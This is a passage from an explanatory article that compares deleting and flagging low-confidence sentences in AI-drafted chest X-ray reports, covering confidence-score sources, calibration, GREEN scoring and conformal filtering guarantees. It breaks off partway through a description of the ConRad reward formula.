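# Deleting or flagging low-confidence sentences in AI-written clinical reports

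## How sentences in an AI-written report are given confidence scores and checked for correctness

In a chest X-ray report, a radiologist describes what the images show so that the patient's doctors can act on it. AI models can now draft these reports. The drafts read fluently, but many of their sentences are wrong. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 40% of sentences contained unsupported content, even for strong models of the time. Several research groups therefore give each sentence a confidence score, which estimates how likely the sentence is to be correct.

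A hospital can use these scores to set a threshold, then delete or flag every sentence that scores below it. Deletion, also called filtering, removes those sentences before anyone reads the draft. Flagging leaves them in and marks them for a clinician to check. Deletion makes the remaining text more accurate on average, but it also removes some correct sentences. How much correct content is lost depends on where the scores come from, how well they separate correct sentences from incorrect ones, and what the researchers count as correct.

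### How a model drafts the findings section

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the X-ray into numerical features. An alignment module converts those features into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the image and everything it has already written.

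In a radiology report, the Indication section gives the reason for the exam, the Findings section describes what is visible, and the Impression section sums up what it means. Most research covers the Findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 models on the Findings leaderboard of ReXrank, a public ranking of report generators, and 9 on its leaderboard for Findings and Impression together. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up, in which MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model, wrote the Findings from the Indication and all the X-rays from one exam.

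Most of the evidence on sentence-level confidence comes from chest X-rays, largely because the data are available. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes chest radiography as the most common imaging study in the world and presents a dataset of the same name, with 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. Each study includes the report a radiologist wrote during routine care, which researchers can compare with a draft. Access is free for anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement. There are other open collections, such as IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus, but researchers use MIMIC-CXR most often. All its patients came through the emergency department of a single Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, so results from it may not apply elsewhere.

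### Where the confidence score comes from

Token probabilities are the source of confidence scores that takes the least computation. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens in a sentence gives a score without running the model again. However, a low score can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. For example, the probability may be split between "small" and "trace" even when almost all of it favors an effusion (fluid around the lung) being present. Proprietary models also do not expose these probabilities, as *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out.

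Scoring a sentence by how well it agrees with repeated samples requires only the model's output. Zhang and colleagues generated one draft at a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and then more reports at a higher one. Each draft sentence's score was the number of further reports that supported it, as judged by GPT-4. For one generator, MedVersa, they flagged any sentence with fewer than six supporting reports. Wang and colleagues sampled ten reports and replaced GPT-4 with a faster parser, which measured how many of a sentence's clinical terms recurred in each sample. The method misses mistakes that the model makes every time. With the generator RaDialog, the least consistent sentence in a report was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the most consistent sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time.

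A probe is a small classifier that reads the drafting model's internal activations. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a probe to output the risk that a finding was false, using the activations of one middle layer of MedVersa for the tokens in that finding. This requires full access to the model and labelled examples, which in this case came from 1,923 studies.

A separate checking model compares the text with the image, or with evidence from the image. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) trained its checker on real findings and deliberately altered ones to detect errors in both the finding and its location. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026), an image classifier scores nine conditions, and a small language model then looks for conflicts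 between those scores and the report, such as a high effusion score when the report contains the words "no effusion". Because a conflict can also result from a classifier error or from the language model misreading the report, Cheng and colleagues want a clinician to review a flag before anyone treats it as an error.

Finally, the model can write its confidence as a number. This works with any model that follows instructions, but the scores are poor without specific training. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked models to end each answer about an X-ray with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL, an open model, gave 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an invented finding, a missed one or both. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained MedGemma to give more accurate scores, using ConRad, a method that rewards the model when its confidence matches how correct its text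 is. Their model writes a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two quite different ways, and it is easy to mix them up.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being correct. If a model is calibrated, then of all the sentences that score 0.7, 70% are correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the sentences into groups by score, often ten groups, and compute:

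ECE = the sum over groups of (share of all sentences in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Zero is perfect. In the tests by Wang and Li, ECE was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. (Those figures are for whole answers, and none of the three is now its maker's latest model.)

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct sentences above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

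Suppose a model scores twenty sentences like this:

| Confidence score | Sentences | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If ten sentences score 0.6 and six of them are correct, and another ten score 0.4 and four of them are correct, calibration is perfect and ECE is zero. Pairing each correct sentence with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The correct sentence scores higher in 36 pairs, the two tie in 48, and the wrong sentence scores higher in 16. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (36 + 24)/100 = 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance. Deleting every sentence that scores below 0.5 would remove six wrong sentences and four correct ones.

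Conversely, scores can be badly calibrated yet rank sentences perfectly. If ten correct sentences all score 0.95 and ten wrong ones all score 0.85, ECE is a very poor 0.45, but AUROC is 1.0 and a threshold of 0.9 deletes exactly the wrong sentences. Discrimination therefore matters more for deletion. Calibration matters for knowing what a threshold means, and it is much easier to repair afterwards. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that judges whether a report supports a given statement. They cut its ECE from 0.1235 to 0.0077 with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that maps old scores to new ones. This curve never reverses the order of two sentences, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

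How good are real rankings? Hardy and colleagues compared several sources on the same MIMIC-CXR findings:

| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on internal states | 0.875 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.800 |
| Spread of token probabilities (entropy) | 0.736 |
| Separate checking model | 0.657 |

The table makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because its training labels came from the same dataset and labelling method as the test labels. The checking model was a general-purpose tool that the team had adapted to radiology, so its last place is weak evidence against checkers built for X-rays. The table doesn't include self-stated scores, for which Bani-Harouni and colleagues report a sentence-level AUROC of 0.558 before ConRad's training and 0.633 after it, with ECE falling from 0.438 to 0.239. Their drafts and correctness labels were different, so these results aren't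 exactly comparable with the table, but 0.633 is close to the value in the toy example above.

### Checking a draft against the radiologist's report

Calculating any of these figures requires judging whether each sentence is correct. Having radiologists reread thousands of drafts is too expensive, so researchers compare each draft with the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same images. This comparison gives two basic measures. Factual precision is the share of statements in the draft that are correct. Completeness, or recall, is the share of findings that should be in the draft that actually are.

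GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, combines the two. A language model reads both reports, counts the findings that match, and counts errors of six types:

- (a) the draft reports a finding that is not in the reference
- (b) the draft misses a finding that is in the reference
- (c) the draft puts a finding in the wrong place
- (d) the draft gets the severity of a finding wrong
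- (e) the draft mentions a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference does not make
- (f) the draft leaves out a comparison that describes a change since an earlier exam

The score is then:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The score counts only errors that could change a clinical decision, and it is 0 if nothing matches. Error types (b) and (f) are omissions, so a draft can lose points for what it leaves out.

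Precision GREEN, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues adapted from GREEN, ignores findings that the draft leaves out. Each sentence is marked as either supported or not supported by the reference report, and the average over all sentences measures factual precision. On this measure, 42% of the sentences in ConRad's drafts were correct.

RadGraph is a parser that extracts single terms for body parts and observations from a report. It labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, so "effusion" and "no effusion" do not match. RadGraph precision is the share of the draft's labelled terms that also appear in the reference, and RadGraph recall is the share of the reference's terms that appear in the draft. If a sentence contains four terms and the reference contains three of them, the sentence's precision is 0.75, whereas its Precision GREEN score would have to be either 0 or 1. F1 combines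 precision and recall into one number and tends to be low. In a table of published results in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the best Findings model, MAIRA-2, reaches 34.6%.

None of these verdicts is fully reliable. Zhang and colleagues had clinicians label 547 sentences, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 84%. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, GREEN's count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by about 1.0 per report. The radiologists differed from each other by 0.83, so a much closer match may not be possible. Huang and colleagues later found weaker agreement on a set of 624 report pairs. The rank correlation with experts' total error counts was only 0.180 for GREEN and 0.014 for RadGraph F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations may be low partly because they compare a ratio with a raw count, which grows with the length of the report.

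A draft's score also depends on how the reference report is worded. Jeong and colleagues scored one unchanged draft against two reference reports that radiologists had judged clinically equivalent. Its GREEN score was 0.833 against the reference that listed the normal findings separately and 0 against the one that condensed them. The reference can also be wrong or incomplete, in which case a true sentence in the draft counts as an error.

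### A six-sentence example

Suppose the reference report has five findings: an enlarged heart, a small left effusion, partial collapse at the base of the left lung, a feeding tube in the stomach and an old rib fracture. The draft has six sentences, each with one finding.

| Finding in the draft | Confidence score | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.9 | yes |
| Small left effusion | 0.8 | yes |
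| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.7 | no |
| Partial collapse, left base | 0.5 | yes |
| Pneumonia, right upper lung | 0.4 | no |
| Collapsed right lung | 0.3 | no |

Three sentences are right and three are wrong, so precision is 0.50. The draft omits the tube and the fracture, so completeness is 3/5. If the three wrong sentences and two omissions all count as clinically significant errors, GREEN is 3/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.375.

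Setting the threshold at 0.6 deletes the three least confident sentences, of which two are wrong and one is right. That leaves two right sentences and one wrong one, so precision rises to 0.67. But the draft now misses three findings instead of two, so completeness drops to 2/5 and GREEN falls to 2/(2 + 1 + 3) = 0.33. Precision GREEN would reflect the gain in precision but not the loss of completeness.

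The ranking in this example is reasonably good, with an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89, slightly above the best figure in the comparison by Hardy and colleagues. The damage comes from the choice of threshold. A threshold of 0.45 would delete only the two wrong sentences and raise GREEN to 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50.

Deletion lowers GREEN whenever the number of right sentences deleted, divided by the number of wrong ones deleted, is greater than the draft's starting GREEN score. Here the ratio is 1/2 and the starting score is 0.375, so GREEN falls. Deleting a wrong sentence removes one error from the denominator of GREEN. Deleting a right sentence removes one match from the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, because the lost match is then counted as a missing finding. The rule assumes that each wrong sentence is a pure invention. If the sentence instead puts a real finding on the wrong side,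 deleting it replaces an error of location with an omission, and GREEN does not improve. ConRad's drafts averaged a GREEN of 0.26. Even if every wrong sentence in such a draft is an invention, deletion has to remove nearly four wrong sentences for every right one to keep the score from falling.

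## The case for deleting: filtering with a statistical guarantee

GREEN counts a missing finding as heavily as an invented one, so by that measure deletion seems to lose more than it gains on a draft with as many errors as ConRad's. The argument for deletion starts from the view that an invented finding is worse. If a draft reports a collapsed lung that isn't there, a doctor may act on it. Filtering out the sentence first leaves the doctor with less text but prevents that mistake.

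Deletion also makes safety independent of the reviewer, because a filter applies the same rule to every draft. A flag only helps if somebody, possibly at the end of a night shift, notices it, goes back to the X-ray and gets the answer right.

Finally, a hospital can limit the error rate before it uses the system. It would like to promise, for example, that at least nine reports in ten will contain no false statement. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 can't guarantee this, even with perfectly calibrated scores, because it applies to single sentences rather than whole reports. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a threshold that provides this guarantee. Their method, conformal filtering, adapts conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at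 a chosen rate. Conformal filtering works with any model and any confidence score, and the only other thing it needs is a set of labelled examples.

### How conformal filtering sets the threshold

The labelled examples form the calibration set. For radiology, they would be past drafts in which someone has marked every statement as true or false. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each draft into separate claims. "Enlarged heart with a small left effusion" is two claims.
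2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each draft, find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, as long as the filter also deletes claims that score exactly at the threshold. A draft with no false claims gets 0.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration drafts, α is the share of reports in which the hospital will tolerate an error, and the brackets mean rounding up.

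The hospital then applies that one threshold to every new draft. New drafts need scores but no labels.

Suppose a hospital has ten calibration drafts, and the lowest safe thresholds, in order, are 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95. The first draft had no errors, and the last contained an invented fracture that the model scored at 0.95. If the hospital wants 80% of its reports to be free of errors, α is 0.2 and k is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9. The ninth value is 0.75, so the filter deletes every sentence that scores 0.75 or less.

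In the earlier six-sentence draft, the enlarged heart (0.9) and the small left effusion (0.8) survive. All three false sentences go, and so does the correct one about partial collapse at the left base. GREEN rises slightly, from 0.375 to 2/5 = 0.40. Other targets give quite different results for the same draft:

| Target share of error-free reports | Position k | Threshold | What is left of the draft |
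|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0.65 | Two correct sentences, one false |
| 80% | 9 | 0.75 | Two correct sentences |
| 90% | 10 | 0.95 | Nothing |
| 95% | 11 | None | Nothing |

At 95%, the formula selects the eleventh of ten values, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration drafts, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new draft, whose own lowest safe threshold is still unknown. If the new draft comes from the same source as the ten calibration drafts, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first nine is 9/11, or 82%, in which case a threshold of 0.75 removes all the draft's false claims. Using the eighth value, the plain 80th percentile, would reduce that chance to 8/11, or 73%.

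Mohri and Hashimoto proved the general version, that a filtered output contains no false claim with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when a higher threshold can only remove claims and no two drafts tie. With n = 400 calibration drafts, the two bounds are about a quarter of a percentage point apart, so the filter is hardly any stricter than the target requires.

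The method was tested on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections, and the claims were labelled by hand. Each claim's score was the number of times it recurred in five further answers. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half the claims. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For competition mathematics, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth. None of these tests was medical, but they are good evidence that the method can work without deleting most of the text.

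### What the guarantee covers and what it assumes

The guarantee applies to a whole report, which makes it hard to meet. If errors were independent, each sentence in a six-sentence report would need a 98.3% chance of being correct for the report to have a 90% chance of being error-free. In ConRad's drafts, 42% of sentences were correct, so under the same assumption, fewer than one six-sentence draft in a hundred would be error-free before filtering.

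The guarantee doesn't show that the scores are good, because Mohri and Hashimoto's proof holds even for random scores, which they included as a baseline. A filter with random scores meets its target by deleting correct and false claims alike until hardly any text is left. Better scores let the filter keep more text at the same target.

The proof assumes that the calibration drafts and the new draft are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Calibrating on last year's drafts and then switching to a new scanner, a different mix of patients or an updated drafting model could break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, deliberately broke it with general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They calibrated on answers from GPT-4 and filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small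 open model. With some scores, the share of error-free answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set restored the share to the target, but filtering then left far more answers empty.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows something unusual. A filter could leave 94% of the ordinary reports error-free but only 60% of the unusual ones, and still meet a 90% target overall. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found similar unevenness in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages were viewed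 less often.

A hospital can instead set a threshold for each group of patients or conditions, but then each group needs its own labelled drafts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a guarantee for each group, but smaller groups get more conservative thresholds and keep less of their text. If a rare condition had only 18 labelled drafts, the filter would delete every sentence at a 95% target. When Cherian and colleagues similarly adjusted the threshold to the topic, the error rate evened out, and the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

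The result is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They expect that variation to shrink as the calibration set grows.

For radiology, the definition of "false" may matter more than any of these statistical conditions, because the guarantee limits whatever the labels count as errors. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to judge 970 AI-written reports against the images. The radiologists also judged the 97 human reports for the same studies and found 30 clinically unacceptable. A filter that uses those 30 reports as ground truth may learn to delete correct findings or keep false ones.

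Earlier conformal work on X-ray reports often used CheXbert, a program that converts a report into a list of conditions, to decide which drafts were acceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues found no positive relationship between CheXbert's scores and the radiologists' judgments. GREEN's scores matched those judgments most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70 after averaging the ten drafts for each study. Their conformal experiments selected sets of whole reports and did not delete sentences, but their point that conformal guarantees apply "to the defined loss, not automatically to clinical safety" also holds for deleting sentences.

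A hospital can also get a guarantee without deleting anything. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a threshold in much the same way, then flags the sentences below it. The guarantee limits the share of documents that contain an unflagged false sentence. In one test, a language model summarized the written Findings from MIMIC-CXR. The test allowed 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged error, and 5.7% did. The system flagged 24.4% of all sentences, including 82.9% of the unsupported ones.

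Because only about 6.6% of all the sentences were unsupported, deleting the flagged ones would have removed more than three supported sentences for every unsupported one. Deletion would have met the same target, with the advantage that the limit applies to the text the doctor reads, without relying on anyone to check flags.

### ConfLVLM: conformal filtering of chest X-ray reports

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied conformal filtering to chest X-ray reports with a system called ConfLVLM. They tested three report generators on 500 MIMIC-CXR images, each from a different patient. Their main results are for MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft. GPT-4o-mini split MAIRA-2's reports into claims, and BiomedCLIP, a small model that matches medical images with text, scored how well each claim fitted the X-ray.

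GPT-4o then labelled the claims with the help of the reference report. A claim was correct only if the reference report directly supported it. Every other claim added to the report's total loss:

| Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the reference report | 3 |
| The reference report doesn't settle the claim, and it is implausible | 2 |
| The reference report doesn't settle the claim, but it is plausible | 1 |

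The user chooses how much total loss to tolerate, with 0 allowing no errors. For each calibration report, ConfLVLM finds the lowest threshold that brings the loss down to that level. The rest of the procedure is the same as before.

The guarantee held in the tests, where the share of MAIRA-2 reports within the tolerance closely followed the target. It is harder to tell how much the filtering removed, because Li and colleagues present the share of claims filtered and the abstention rate (the share of reports with nothing left) as curves, without giving values in the text. Both rose with the target, and both were lowest with BiomedCLIP's scores. At a 90% target, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut the abstention rate by more than half. Before filtering, the median report had a loss of 7, far above even the looser tolerance.

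A tolerance of 3 is not obviously safe, though. It allows a report to contradict the radiologist once, for example by saying "no effusion" when the radiologist described one. It treats that report the same as one with three plausible extra findings, some of which may be real findings that the radiologist didn't mention. A tolerance of 0 is too strict, because a single true but unmentioned finding makes a report fail. That raises the threshold, so the filter also deletes other correct findings.

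ConfLVLM also gives an empty report a loss of zero. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they leave omission for future work and concentrate on whether the remaining claims are true. Conformal filtering needs some output that is always safe, because otherwise a draft in which every claim is false would have no safe threshold and the proof would fail. Mohri and Hashimoto rely on the same convention. But a filter that deleted every sentence of every report would then have a loss of zero. A doctor would notice a blank report, but could miss that a report had lost one of its three findings, because it would still look complete.

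### The objection that too little text survives, and the replies

Cherian and colleagues measured how much filtering removes from answers to several thousand medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. With the scoring method that Mohri and Hashimoto favored and a guarantee that 90% of answers would be error-free, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims.

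One of their example questions is how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. The model's answer included the recommended age, the number of doses, the gap between them and advice to consult a healthcare provider. Meeting the 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly all of it. A patient would have learned almost nothing from what remained, but it would still have counted as a success under the method.

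A defender of deletion can reply that the filter removes so much because the scores are poor. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible under the same guarantee. Mean retention rose to 39%. That's a large improvement without changing the drafting model, though the filter still removed most of the claims.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) shows more clearly how much the score matters. It compared several scores under one filtering rule, using descriptions of ordinary photographs written by LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. With token probabilities as the score (AUROC 0.611), the filter removed every claim from 74% of the descriptions. When the score was the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a claim was true (AUROC 0.819), that fell to 25%. With two newer models,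 the same score left no description empty.

The yes-or-no score did not help everywhere. When LLaVA-1.5 described specific kinds of birds, cars and dogs, the filter emptied 78% of the descriptions, more than the 61% that Atabuzzaman and colleagues list for ConfLVLM. ConfLVLM's abstention rate ranged from 30% to 77% across all their tests. The guarantee from Atabuzzaman and colleagues is also weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's. It caps the average share of false claims in the remaining text, at 17% in these experiments, so a report that passes can still contain errors. They recommend human oversight wherever safety is critical.

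Better confidence scores can't make up for errors in the calibration labels. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped a random 5% of the calibration labels for the LLaVA-1.5 photographs, the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 53.5%. Flipping 15% raised it to 77.1%. The filter stayed within its error limit throughout, because the flipped labels made high-scoring false claims seem more common than they were, which raised the threshold. Label errors of this size are realistic in radiology, where GPT-4 disagreed with clinicians on 16% of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues checked. But those disagreements may not be random, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that a systematic bias could instead set the threshold too low.

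The other response is to offer a weaker guarantee. Cherian and colleagues developed an adaptive method that estimates, for each question, how strong a guarantee is possible while keeping at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the answer. In most examples the filter kept at least 70%, and the guarantees ranged from 50% to 85%. The guarantees were also accurate. Among answers with a stated probability of about 70% of being error-free, about 70% were. For the shingles question, the level was 63%, and the filter kept nearly the whole answer.

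The adaptive method is a sensible way to handle the trade-off, but it weakens much of the original case for deletion. A 63% guarantee allows a 37% chance that the text contains at least one false claim. No hospital could send out such a report without review, so safety would again depend on the reviewer. The method is more useful for deciding how carefully to read a draft than for replacing the reviewer.

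### Measures that stop counting empty answers as successes

Research in 2026 shows the downsides of filtering more clearly, although the main studies cover general question answering rather than clinical text. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and writes an answer based on them.

Chen and colleagues proposed several measures to replace the plain share of error-free outputs. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left. Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers that are error-free. Sufficient correctness measures whether the remaining text has enough correct information to answer the question. A conditional version includes only answers that were sufficient before filtering, which separates the filter's damage from flaws in the original draft. A radiology version might measure whether a filtered report still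 answers the question for which the doctor ordered the X-ray.

The filters that Chen and colleagues tested on biographies kept few of the true claims at high targets, whichever score they used. Larger scoring models did not reliably do better. On the same task, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement matched or beat the scores from much larger language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. A hospital might therefore be able to run a good checker with little computation, but using a larger one may not stop the filter from deleting true claims.

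Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much filtering removes from answers to questions that may take several rounds of searching. They tested two models on three sets of 60 questions. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the outputs counted as error-free, up from between 55.6% and 76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any text left. Empty answers counted as error-free. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini answering questions from a search engine, the error-free rate was 96.4% overall but 71.7% among the few answers that still had text.

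The guarantee covers all answers together, including empty ones, so that last figure doesn't violate it. But a reader who sees a non-empty answer can't assume that it has a 95% chance of being error-free, and neither could a doctor reading a filtered X-ray report.

The problem persists with a newer model. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could decide whether to search again, up to three searches in total. The three question sets were HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents; Natural Questions, which comes from a search engine; and TriviaQA.

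| Question set | Target | Answers with text left | Claims kept | Error-free among answers with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
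| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

Rehman and Yeh separate the two ways of succeeding with a short formula:

Share counted as error-free = share empty + (share with text × share error-free among those with text)

For Natural Questions at a 95% target, this gives roughly 0.83 + (0.17 × 0.89), or about 98%. Empty answers account for 83 of those 98 points. Of the non-empty answers, 89.1% are error-free, compared with 65.3% of the unfiltered answers, but the system answers only about one question in six. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, kept 11.8% of its claims on the same questions, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna did.

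These results probably overstate how much anyone with more data would have to delete. Each calibration set had only 30 examples, so a 95% target puts the threshold at position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, the highest value. A single confident error therefore sets the threshold for every output. On HotpotQA, lowering the target to 92.5% moves the threshold to the 29th value and roughly doubles the share of claims that GPT-6 Luna keeps, from 23.6% to 49.1%. If a hospital calibrated on several hundred labelled reports, its threshold would depend less on one bad draft.

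Both studies also used fairly crude scores, which measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages and how well those passages matched the search query. An X-ray draft is based on an image rather than retrieved passages, so a filter for it would use different scores and could keep a larger or smaller share of the text.

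## The case for flagging: keep the sentence and send it to a clinician

A radiologist normally reads a draft before it reaches the patient's doctor. The argument for flagging is that the radiologist can do more with a doubtful sentence than a filter can.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried deleting low-confidence sentences from ConRad's drafts, which raised factual precision but lowered GREEN. They concluded that such sentences should be "flagged for human review rather than automatically removed". Wang and colleagues had earlier tried deleting the least consistent sentences from RaDialog's reports. They called this "too coarse for practical application", because a sentence in a radiology report often makes several clinical claims and deleting it removes them all. In "Enlarged heart with a new right effusion", for example, one finding may be right and the other wrong. Conformal filtering avoids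 this problem by first splitting the draft into single claims. The broader case for flagging depends on what a clinician can do with a flagged sentence.

### What a clinician can do with a marked sentence

A radiologist can correct a flagged sentence. In the earlier six-sentence draft, a threshold of 0.6 flags the partial collapse at the left base (0.5), the pneumonia (0.4) and the collapsed right lung (0.3), but keeps all three in the text. If the radiologist checks the X-ray and judges all three correctly, she keeps the partial collapse and deletes the two invented findings, which raises GREEN from 0.375 to 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50. Deleting all three sentences lowered it to 0.33. If the radiologist ignores the flags, GREEN stays at 0.375.

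Correction helps most when a sentence is nearly right. If the draft puts a real effusion on the wrong side, the radiologist can fix it by changing one word. Deleting the sentence omits the effusion and leaves no trace, so the radiologist has to find it unaided. A filter could list the deleted sentences at the bottom of the draft, but checking that list would be the same work as checking flags, so this would be a form of flagging.

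The clinician can also use information that doesn't go into the score. ConRad's model works from the current X-rays and the Indication. The scores from Wang and colleagues measure only whether the model repeats itself. In one of their examples, the least consistent sentence referred to an earlier exam that didn't exist. A radiologist can check for an earlier exam in the patient's record.

This advantage varies with the model and the reader. The company Harrison.ai says its drafting system uses earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A score from such a system could reflect much of the same information. While a radiologist has the images on a diagnostic screen, a family doctor who reads the report later may have only the text.

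Another argument for flagging is that deletion turns a confidence score, which is a probability, into a yes-or-no decision. If the scores are calibrated, a collapsed lung reported with a score of 0.3 is real three times in ten, which is a good reason to look at the X-ray again. However, flagging also uses a threshold, and a plain yellow highlight shows the radiologist only that the score fell below it. To preserve the probability, the design has to show the score, or at least several levels of confidence, and the scores have to be roughly accurate.

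Finally, a hospital can log the corrections and use them to improve the system. Each decision to keep, edit or remove a sentence is a label from someone who has seen the image, and it may be better than a label made by a language model comparing the sentence with an old report. The log wouldn't need to be enormous, since ConRad's sentence-level training used only 1,500 samples.

But logging is a weaker argument for flagging than it seems, because a hospital that deletes sentences can also save them and compare them with the radiologist's signed report. Also, if radiologists mostly check flagged sentences, the log will have few labels for unflagged ones, including errors the model made with high confidence. Training on the log could leave those errors in place.

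Most of these advantages disappear when nobody reviews the text. The sentence goes uncorrected, the clinician's extra information goes unused, and the log stays empty. The score is still a probability, so a mark could warn the patient's doctor that a finding is doubtful, but the doctor may have no way to check it. In the six-sentence example, the doctor would receive both of the invented statements that deletion would have removed. Deletion therefore protects better against false statements when text goes unreviewed.

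### How ConRad trains a model to rate its own sentences

Dividing ConRad's 0-to-10 ratings by ten turns them into probabilities. The training method is reinforcement learning. The model produces several rated reports for the same X-rays, a formula gives each one a reward, and the training makes the better-rewarded ratings more likely. The formula applies the logarithmic scoring rule to each rating, using Precision GREEN to decide whether the sentence was correct:

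Reward = 100 × the average over sentences of [f × ln(q) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)]

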